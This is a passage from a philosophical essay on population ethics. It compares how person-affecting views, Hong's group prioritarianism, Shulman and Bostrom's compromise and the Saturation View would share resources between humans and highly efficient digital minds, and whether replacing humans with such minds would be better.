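Total prioritarians would rather spend spare resources on creating ten super-beneficiaries than on raising the welfare of each of the 100 humans from 100 to 101. Under Nebel's rule, the humans should get the resources, because each of them would have a small complaint if we created the super-beneficiaries, while no super-beneficiary would have one if we did not. If no human could benefit from the resources, nobody would have a complaint either way, and we ought to create the super-beneficiaries, since this would raise both total and average welfare.

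The rule has a more surprising result when we also decide how to share resources after creation. Suppose again that 100 humans and 1,000 super-beneficiaries would have 10,000 units of resources between them.

| Choice | Each human's welfare | Each super-beneficiary's welfare | Who has a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not create them | 100 | none exist | nobody |
| Create them, give humans everything | 100 | 0 | the super-beneficiaries |
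| Create them, share at η = 2 | 76 | about 2,400 | both |
| Create them, give them everything | 0 | 10,000 | the humans |

Not creating the super-beneficiaries is the only choice that leaves nobody with a complaint, so anyone who foresees the conflict should choose it. This supports Agar's argument that humans have a reason not to create them. But by the same reasoning, parents should not have a second child if the first would lose by sharing with a sibling, unless the parents' own wish for another child gives them a strong enough complaint. Many will think that the second child's good life should count for something.

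Replacing living humans is also wrong under Nebel's rule. A human who loses her resources to make room for ten super-beneficiaries has a strong complaint, and the ten have none if they never exist.

But once super-beneficiaries exist, they too can be made better or worse off. Shulman and Bostrom note that the complications from person-affecting principles then "drop away". If we add up everyone's claims, a large enough digital population leaves humans almost nothing, as in the earlier results for sharing. If we compare claims one pair at a time, the number of claimants no longer matters, but a starving super-beneficiary would still have a stronger claim to a unit of resources than an equally starving human, because it would gain a thousand times as much.

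Humans might try to settle the terms in advance by agreeing to create a digital mind only if it receives no more than a modest share. The mind could not complain about being created on these terms if it would otherwise never have existed. Once it exists, though, humans must choose whether to keep to the terms, and the mind could complain about being held to them, because it would fare better otherwise. The agreement gives humans lasting protection only if something besides welfare, such as the importance of keeping promises, can outweigh that complaint.

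### Humans who are not yet born

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the person-affecting idea as the view that morality is about making people happy, not about making happy people. Shulman and Bostrom infer that if we have duties only to existing people, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and a duty not to create them if this would harm existing people. Presumably the duty not to create them does not apply if the people who would suffer belong to a future generation. Small changes in when couples meet and conceive alter which children they have, and the arrival of digital minds would have a much larger effect. A human born into poverty in 2200 could not complain that we should not have created digital minds, since she would then never have been born.

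In one version of what Parfit called the non-identity problem, we can exploit the environment, which benefits people now alive but leaves future people with mediocre lives, or conserve it, which leaves future people very well off. Different people will be born depending on which we choose. Exploitation seems clearly worse, yet it is worse for nobody in the future, because the people with mediocre lives would not otherwise have existed.

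Strong person-affecting views hold that one world is better or worse than another only if it is respectively better or worse for somebody. On these views, exploiting resources is no worse than conserving them. Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict person-affecting view also gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and may even give us a reason not to if doing so would make people now alive worse off. They think most people would reject the strict view for that reason.

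Weak person-affecting views hold that being better for somebody is one important way a world can be better, but not the only way. On these views, conserving resources can be better because future people would have more welfare. Hong pointed out that the same reasoning also allows Beneficent Replacement. Swapping one human for ten super-beneficiaries may not make the world better in the person-affecting way, but it can still make the world better overall.

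Giving extra weight to existing people does not change this result much. Suppose we count their welfare ten times as much as the welfare of new beings. Taking all 100 units from a living human then counts as a loss of 1,000, while the ten super-beneficiaries add 100,000. The human is safe only if we count her welfare more than 1,000 times as much. Humans not yet conceived get no extra weight.

### Why the strong view makes worlds incomparable

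The strong view blocks Beneficent Replacement, but Hong showed how much it must give up to do so. It implies that a world of 100 humans is neither better nor worse than a world where ten super-beneficiaries exist in place of one of those humans, because nobody is better or worse off in either world than in the other.

The strong view also implies that the first two worlds are not equally good. Imagine a third world just like the second, except that Siri has 100 times as much welfare. It is better than the second, because it is better for Siri and worse for nobody. If the first two worlds were equally good, the third would also be better than the first. But on the strong view it is not, because nobody is better off in the third world than in the first, where Siri does not exist. The first two worlds must therefore be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

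One premise of the argument is that existing is not better for Siri than never existing. Defenders of the wide person-affecting principle deny this, so they can hold that the welfare of new super-beneficiaries makes the world better.

Incomparability protects humans only weakly, because it also means that replacing them would not make the world worse. It can also permit a series of choices that ends badly. Suppose engineers plan to create Siri with a welfare of 10,000, then switch to creating Sam with 5,000, then switch back to Siri but with only 100. Each switch is between incomparable worlds, so neither makes the world worse, but the final plan is far worse for Siri than the first.

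Most people also think it is wrong to create a being whose life will be miserable. Shulman and Bostrom describe asymmetric views on which bad new lives count against an outcome but good ones do not count in its favour. These views could require humans to make large sacrifices to avoid creating digital minds with enormous negative welfare. Some versions also require us to keep the net welfare of the future above zero. Under those versions, if we expect many bad lives, creating enough super-beneficiaries to offset them may become very important, even though nobody has a claim to exist.

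### Replacement without harm

Digital minds could replace humans without taking anything from anyone alive, because humans could have fewer children. Hong's sequence, in which ten super-beneficiaries replace one human at each step, could then finish within a few generations.

On the strong view, each step leads to a world incomparable with the one before, so we cannot object that the process as a whole makes things worse. On weak views that care enough about total or average welfare, each step is an improvement. Nebel's rule is the least favourable to humans. The unborn humans have no complaint, and neither do the super-beneficiaries if people have children instead. If no living person has a complaint either, the last clause applies and we must choose the impartially best option. Nebel assumes for simplicity that an outcome with greater total and average welfare is better, and the super-beneficiaries'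 world has more of both. The rule therefore requires gradual replacement, although it forbids rapid replacement at the expense of living humans.

Nebel was writing about possible children, not digital minds, and he allows for a more complicated account of which outcomes are impartially best. That account would help humans only if it ranked the human world above the digital one, and neither total prioritarianism nor pluralist egalitarianism does.

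### The digital mind that already exists

On a person-affecting view, merely possible digital minds have no claims, but even one existing digital mind could have an enormous claim. Shulman and Bostrom point out that faster hardware benefits existing minds that were running more slowly. Even a strong person-affecting view must count this benefit, because it makes someone better off. If the view simply adds up the welfare of existing beings, a mind a thousand times as efficient as a human at turning resources into welfare should get all the resources.

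Strong priority can protect humans from a single super-beneficiary, as it did when one human shared with one super-beneficiary. If the view also covers only beings who already exist, it protects humans well against the billions of minds that somebody might create too.

It stops doing so when somebody copies the mind, if each copy counts as a new individual with claims of its own. If a copy instead counts as the same individual running in two places, the original could claim the resources needed for copying as a benefit to itself.

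Living humans could ask for similar benefits. Shulman and Bostrom expect technology to make humans happier too, though this might take more resources than designing happy digital minds from scratch. Radical changes to a person's psychology might also destroy her identity. If so, the happier being would be someone else, and the human would have a complaint against the procedure that replaced her.

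### What a defender of humanity can reply

Defenders can argue that gradual replacement does harm some living people. Many want to have descendants or care whether humanity survives. On a preference theory of welfare, ending humanity might make them worse off even if it happened after they died. Possible super-beneficiaries have no competing complaints, so under Nebel's rule even a small complaint could make replacement wrong. Each new generation that cared about humanity's future would have the same complaint, so the protection need not end with people alive today.

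This depends on what people want. A generation that welcomed digital minds as its successors would have no such complaint, and hedonists would count the frustrated wish only if it made someone's experience worse. Nebel notes that some who accept complaints might let an outcome's goodness outweigh them in certain cases. A gain of nearly ten million units that leaves 100 humans mildly disappointed looks like a strong candidate for such a case.

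Another reply is to drop the last clause of Nebel's rule, so that when nobody has a complaint we may choose any option. Gradual replacement would then be permissible but not required. However, if future people's welfare gives us a reason to conserve the environment, even though different people would be born if we did, it is hard to see why the greater welfare of super-beneficiaries gives us no reason to replace future humans with them. Defenders who accept Anonymity cannot appeal to the difference between humans and digital minds, because Anonymity rules out extra weight for being human.

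A sufficiency threshold might explain the difference. We could hold that we must not leave future people with less than enough, whoever they turn out to be, but that we have no reason to replace people who have enough with beings who have more. Mediocre lives in the conservation case might fall below the threshold, while humans at 100 would be above it. This view would have to drop the sufficientarian tie-break that favours greater surplus. It would also need an answer for the future humans who will surely fall below the threshold. If engineers could make digital minds that never fell below it, a duty to ensure that everyone has enough would again favour the digital minds.

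## Priority for groups and a small share for humanity

Prioritarians, egalitarians and sufficientarians weigh welfare differently, but all look at how individuals fare. Hong thinks this is why they cannot resist Beneficent Replacement, which means replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries. His alternative, group prioritarianism, holds that a benefit does more good when it goes to a member of a worse-off group.

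### Why groups might matter

Suppose two equally qualified and equally well-off people apply for a job that would benefit them equally. One belongs to a historically privileged group and the other to a historically marginalized one. Hong suggests that hiring the second may do more good, because it also helps the worse-off group. Similarly, if one group once oppressed another and the two are now equally well off, it may be better to move some welfare to the group that suffered, even if the total stays the same. Ordinary prioritarians see no reason for either choice.

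People often explain such judgements by appealing to diversity or justice. Hong's explanation uses only welfare, but it fits reparations imperfectly. If a group had been worse off in the past because of bad harvests rather than oppression, group prioritarians would favour the same transfer. Many supporters of reparations, however, think the transfer is justified because the group was wronged.

Hong also imagines a choice between a nature reserve and a shopping mall. The reserve would let 100 polar bears live at 5 units of welfare a year each. The mall would destroy their habitat and give 1,000 humans one extra unit each. The mall produces more welfare, 1,000 units against 500, yet some people would choose the reserve. Hong concedes that ordinary prioritarians might choose it too. For example, if each human already has 100 units and we value each individual's welfare by its square root, the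 bears' lives add about 224 and the humans' gains about 50.

The two views give different answers if the mall would serve 10,000 humans. If we value each individual's welfare separately and add up the results, the humans' gains are worth about 499, more than the bears' lives. If we instead take the square root of each group's total, the humans' gains are worth about 5 and the bears' lives about 22.

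### The group formula

Hong measures the value of an outcome by

O = g(W_h) + g(W_s),

where W_h is the total welfare of all humans, W_s is the total welfare of all super-beneficiaries, and g is a priority function like the ones that prioritarians apply to individuals.

The formula treats each group as a single being, so the two groups get the shares that ordinary prioritarians would give to one human and one super-beneficiary. Under the square root, humans get about 0.1 per cent if super-beneficiaries are a thousand times as efficient, and about 0.01 per cent if they are ten thousand times as efficient. Under the logarithm, each group gets half in both cases.

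Group prioritarians don't give super-beneficiaries a larger share of resources when more copies are made. If the same resources support a million minds instead of ten, each mind has less, but the group's total welfare is the same. With a million super-beneficiaries per human and η = 2, ordinary prioritarians leave humans 0.003 per cent of the resources, while group prioritarians give them 97 per cent.

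The formula can also make replacement a loss, because each extra super-beneficiary adds less value as their group's total grows, and each human becomes more valuable as humans become fewer. The table follows the running example, in which ten super-beneficiaries replace each human, one human at a time.

| World | Value with the square root | Value with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 99 humans, 10 super-beneficiaries | 416 | 20.7 |
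| 50 humans, 500 super-beneficiaries | 2,307 | 23.9 |
| 1 human, 990 super-beneficiaries | 3,156 | 20.7 |
| No humans, 1,000 super-beneficiaries | 3,162 | falls without limit |

Under the logarithm, replacing humans improves the world until half of them are gone, then makes it worse, and losing the last human is the worst loss of all. Under the square root, which Hong uses for his main calculation, every replacement in this small world is an improvement, including the last. Humanity's ideal share of 0.1 per cent would support only a tenth of one human, and keeping one human is best only if the world has enough resources for more than 250. Hong notes that 100 is an underestimate of how many humans the universe could support. If it could support a trillion, 0.1 per cent would support a billion.

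### What individuals lose

Group prioritarians protect humans from a large digital population by giving less weight to how each digital mind fares. Suppose there are 100 humans, 100 million super-beneficiaries and 10,000 units of resources. Under the logarithm, each group gets 5,000 units. Each human then has a welfare of 50 and each super-beneficiary 0.05, yet moving resources from the humans to these much worse-off beings would make the outcome worse. Hong accepts that a small benefit to a better-off individual can be better than a large one to a worse-off individual, if the first belongs to a much more disadvantaged group. He thinks we must accept this to stop needy super-beneficiaries from crowding out human needs.

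The view therefore violates Anonymity, because the weight it gives an individual's welfare depends on their group. In the example, the logarithm gives a unit of welfare for a human a thousand times as much weight as a unit for a super-beneficiary. If an exact digital copy of a human brain belongs to the digital group, its pleasure counts for a thousandth as much as the same pleasure in the original human, which conflicts with the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination.

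If the copies belong to the human group instead, the humans' share is no longer safe for biological humans. Hong assumes for simplicity that a group's welfare is the sum of its members' welfare, so resources within the human group should go to whichever members gain the most welfare from them. If the copies take fewer resources to sustain than biological humans, they should get the whole human share.

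### Forming new groups

Another awkward result of Hong's formula is that oppression can seem to improve the world. Suppose a single group has a total welfare of 1,000, which the square root values at 31.6. The group then splits in two because people who aren't bald begin to oppress bald people slightly, leaving the bald with a total of 499 and the others with 500. The two square roots add up to about 44.7, so the score rises although total welfare has fallen. This happens because g gives more weight to the first units of welfare in any group, as ordinary prioritarians do with the first units in a new life.

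Hong calls this ridiculous and responds with the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, which holds that populations containing different groups are incomparable. It adapts the person-affecting idea to groups. On this view, we should favour making existing groups happy but be neutral about creating new happy ones.

Under this principle, we cannot claim that the world would be better with super-beneficiaries in it. Hong argues that, unlike the strong person-affecting view, it also allows us to say that replacing humanity would be worse. Humanity already exists, so it is too late to create a world that never contained humans. We can choose between a world with only humans, one where humans and super-beneficiaries coexist, and one where super-beneficiaries replace humans, who die out. The last two contain the same two groups, so we can compare them. If g gives enough weight to the smaller total,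 the world where humans survive is better.

The group principle also handles some choices about future people more easily. In Hong's version of the conservation case, exploiting the environment gives people alive now 110 units and future people 50, while conserving it gives each population 100. Different people will be born depending on the choice, but they all belong to the human group. Conserving is better because it gives that group 200 units instead of 160.

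In an earlier draft of the paper, posted under the initials FSH, he defended the principle with an example about species. Suppose a new species of insect would evolve if we used up resources now, and a new species of bird with better lives would evolve if we saved those resources. If both species would have lives worth living, he saw no reason for us to give up our own welfare for the birds.

The drawback is that many outcomes cannot be compared. Splitting a group by oppression now makes the world neither better nor worse. A world with only humans is also incomparable with one that humans share with super-beneficiaries. If super-beneficiaries arrived and every human's welfare fell from 100 to 50, the outcome would not be worse. If they lived on spare resources and every human's welfare rose to 200, the outcome would not be better.

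Hong considers a weaker principle under which effects on groups are only one of several things that matter. Forming a group by oppression could then be worse because it lowers total welfare, but replacing humanity could also be better overall because it raises total welfare enormously. He prefers the strong principle "in the interests of humanity", which won't persuade anyone still deciding whether humanity should have a share.

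### Which groups count

The implications of Hong's view depend on how we divide beings into groups. If every individual is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everybody belongs to one group, it becomes total utilitarianism or whatever other theory we use to add up welfare within groups. As a rule of thumb, Hong suggests that the features that define a group should help explain large differences in welfare. Being a super-beneficiary meets this test, while having a surname that begins with K does not.

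The rule isn't strict. Hong notes that we may treat a minority as a distinct group even if it is as well off as the majority, as with Cantonese speakers in China. Humans surrounded by a large population of AI systems whose welfare is at ordinary human levels could likewise have a claim to their own schools, recreation centres and planets. Because the two groups are equally efficient, Hong's formula would then give humans half of all resources, whatever the shape of g.

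Someone might object that even people with exactly the same welfare as Bob could count as a group. Hong replies by comparing his view with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are claims like "if A had happened, B would have happened". On Lewis's theory, such a claim is true if B happens in the possible worlds most like ours in which A happens. We judge which worlds are most like ours partly by which counterfactuals seem true. Hong says we should likewise decide which groups matter by which transfers between groups seem to be improvements. Moving welfare to Bob's group just because it is Bob's group is obviously not an improvement, so that group doesn't matter.

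This reply rules out absurd groups, but it makes the theory less useful as an argument. Whether humans and super-beneficiaries are distinct groups now depends partly on whether we already think humans should have a share. Someone who thinks humans should not have one can reject the grouping. In the earlier draft, Hong doubted that anyone could find a good theory of which groups count, although he thought his view could do without one.

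### Egyptology and the neglected masses

Group prioritarians must sometimes study history to decide whom to help. Suppose Asim and Brandon are equally well off, but Asim is Egyptian and Brandon is not. If ancient Egypt had a golden age that gave Egyptians a higher total wellbeing than everyone else, group prioritarians would give a chocolate bar to Brandon before Asim. Hong thinks this is less troubling than Parfit's Egyptology objection to the average view, because the golden age doesn't make it bad to help Egyptians or bad that they continue to exist. He considers sensitivity to history an advantage, since reparations depend on it.

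But counting past welfare weakens humanity's claim to a share of future resources, because humans already have past welfare and super-beneficiaries would start with none. In the running example, if past humans enjoyed 2,000 units of welfare, the logarithm gives future humans 4,000 of the 10,000 units of resources instead of 5,000. Under the square root, even one past life with 100 units of welfare leaves future humans with nothing. If 100 billion humans have lived with 100 units each, the square root gives future humans nothing until there are enough resources to support 100 trillion people. Hong could ignore the past when dividing resources, but his case for reparations requires him to count it.

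The objection that worries Hong more involves two groups. The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals, and the Masses are an astronomically large number of people whose lives are barely worth living. We can either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or create one more royal whose life is just okay. Hong says that, on this view, creating the royal is better if g is concave enough and the Masses are numerous enough, because the Masses have the higher total welfare.

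The objection does not apply to the two curves in Hong's own calculations. Suppose ten royals have welfare of 1,000 each, a trillion people (the Masses) have 1 each, and a new royal would have 50. Under the square root, doubling the welfare of the Masses adds about 414,000, while the new royal adds 0.25. Under the logarithm, the doubling adds 0.69 and the new royal 0.005. Only a curve stronger than the logarithm gives the result Hong fears. At η = 2, the new royal adds about a million times as much as the doubling. But these stronger curves are also the ones that give humans more than half of the resources when super-beneficiaries are more efficient.

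Hong suggests measuring a group's welfare differently, so that the total matters most when the group is small and the average when it is large. The Masses would then count as the worse-off group. He also considers accepting the result. Humans are the Few compared with insects, so a theory that always favours the Masses might give insects everything. But a theory that always favours the Few would leave humans nothing, because humans are the Masses compared with super-beneficiaries. Hong thinks group prioritarianism is a reasonable middle ground.

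### Many kinds of digital mind

The calculations so far assume one digital group. If there are k groups, including humans, and g is the logarithm, each group gets 1/k of the resources, so humans get half with one kind of digital mind, a tenth with nine and about 0.1 per cent with 999. If g is the square root and digital minds are a thousand times as efficient as humans, ten kinds of digital mind would leave humans 0.01 per cent. Humans' share therefore shrinks as the number of digital groups grows, just as it shrinks under ordinary prioritarianism as the number of digital individuals grows.

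According to the earlier draft, without a group-affecting principle we could hardly deny that super-beneficiaries should replace humanity "provided the supers are sufficiently diverse." Under the principle, replacing a human with ten super-beneficiaries from a new group is neither better nor worse. Hong adds in the published paper that we cannot really make each new super-beneficiary part of a new group, because we would have to treat each group in a completely different way socially.

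That may be true of a new group for every ten minds, but a thousand groups would reduce humanity's share to 0.1 per cent under the logarithm. Designers might build minds with very different capacities for welfare, which would satisfy Hong's own rule of thumb. Under the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, adding a new kind of mind never makes the world worse, so the principle gives us no reason to stop. After each addition, however, the best distribution of resources gives humans less.

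Humans could also try to divide themselves into groups. The job case requires groups within humanity. If ten human groups and one digital group each get an equal share, humans keep ten elevenths. But the polar bear case seems to treat a species as a group, and if a million species of insect also count, the logarithm leaves humans about 0.0001 per cent. A defender could say that humanity, digital minds and insects are the only groups that matter here, but Hong's theory does not yet explain why.

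### The 99.99 per cent compromise

Hong was struck that his figure of 0.01 per cent matches the share that Shulman and Bostrom had already proposed for humans, which they reached without changing the theory of value. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. The split is about 99.99 per cent as good for a total utilitarian as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and could be more than 90 per cent as good for ordinary humans as giving humans everything.

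A policy that is nearly best by both standards is worth accepting when neither side is sure of getting its way. If each extreme has an even chance, humans and total utilitarians can each expect about half of what they want. On these estimates, humans should prefer the compromise unless they are more than 90 per cent sure of getting everything, and total utilitarians unless they are more than about 99.99 per cent sure. Shulman and Bostrom argue for aiming at it because it limits the damage if our moral views are mistaken, respects moral disagreement, and makes sense in bargaining and practical politics.

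They don't claim that the compromise is best according to the correct moral theory, so it may appeal to people who reject Hong's formula. It also doesn't require anyone to decide which groups matter. But its reasons can fail for a total utilitarian who is certain of her view and has complete power, because she would lose a little value by sparing the humans' share. If she accepted Hong's theory instead, she would have a reason to spare it even with that certainty and power.

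The figures are similar because of the numbers Hong chose. Under the square-root function, humans get 0.01 per cent if super-beneficiaries are ten thousand times as efficient, but 0.0001 per cent if they are a million times as efficient. The compromise depends instead on how much humans can do with a small share of a very rich world.

Shulman and Bostrom think such an agreement will be harder to keep than to describe. One approach is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve it and will design later generations to want the same. They think choosing minds' preferences so that the minds will consent raises a further ethical question. They also point out that people already accept the cost of protecting some minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They would have any consensus policy include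 measures to prevent the large-scale creation of misery, even if this leaves humans somewhat worse off.

### Variety instead of groups

Hong wanted to capture the value of diversity without treating diversity as a value in itself. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that William MacAskill wrote while working with Christian Tarsney, does treat variety as valuable in itself. It compares a world of very different excellent lives with a world of the same size in which everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. On most theories, the world of copies is better. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off member would improve that world. The improved world has the same welfare levels as the world of copies, so by Anonymity the two are equally good. The world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world.

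The Saturation View avoids this by giving up Anonymity, as group prioritarians also do. On this view, each possible type of experience is a point on a landscape, with similar types close together. An experience brightens its own point, and nearby points to a lesser extent, in proportion to its welfare. As a region grows brighter, the same welfare adds less and less value, and no region's value can exceed a fixed limit. The value of a world is the sum of the values of all regions, minus a similar sum for bad experiences.

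A simplified version shows how this could favour humans. Suppose each region is worth x/(x + 1), where x is its total welfare in millions of units, and all the super-beneficiaries are copies with the same type of experience. The first ten super-beneficiaries add about 909 times as much value as one human would add to an empty region. But once there are a little over 3,000 copies, ten more add less than the human would, so, as in Hong's formula, we should keep the human.

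On the Saturation View, though, humans matter because their experiences are unlike those of the copies, not because humanity has lower total welfare. If designers can create super-beneficiaries with a new type of experience, ten of them again add about 909 times as much as the human. If digital minds can have experiences just like ours, keeping humans adds no variety. The view also gives us a reason to create strange new kinds of digital mind, while the Strong Group-Affecting Principle is neutral about creating them.

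The limits might matter only in enormous populations. Forethought suggests that it could take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies of one type to reach half of the maximum value for that type. In smaller populations, the view agrees closely with total utilitarianism. A world of 100 humans and 1,000 super-beneficiaries is far below the limit, so on this view replacing the humans would be better. The need for such large numbers also weakens the Egyptology objection, since ancient lives affect the value of new ones only if they are similar and extremely numerous.

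By the draft's own account, its main difficulty arises in very bad worlds. If suffering saturates as happiness does, then adding a vast amount of suffering and one barely good life can improve a world that already contains enough similar suffering. A designer who ran one miserable program trillions of times might then do little further harm, which is a serious drawback for a theory meant to guide the creation of digital minds. If suffering does not saturate, preventing a tiny chance of astronomical suffering can matter more than almost anything else.

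Others object to the idea that variety has value in itself. *The Reified Referent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines two beings in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one gets a foot massage and the other a wonderful meal, while in a second world both get the meal. All of these experiences are equally good. Nobody is better off in the varied world, so the post argues that only an imaginary observer could prefer it. It adds that a group is a useful idea but has no moral standing of its own, which directly challenges Hong.

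Hong can reply that a group's welfare is just the sum of its members' welfare. But his formula also makes the value of one person's pleasure depend on how well other members of her group are doing, including people she will never meet. For ordinary prioritarians, that value depends only on how well her own life goes, so they can explain why helping her matters more without appealing to the lives of others, as group prioritarians must.
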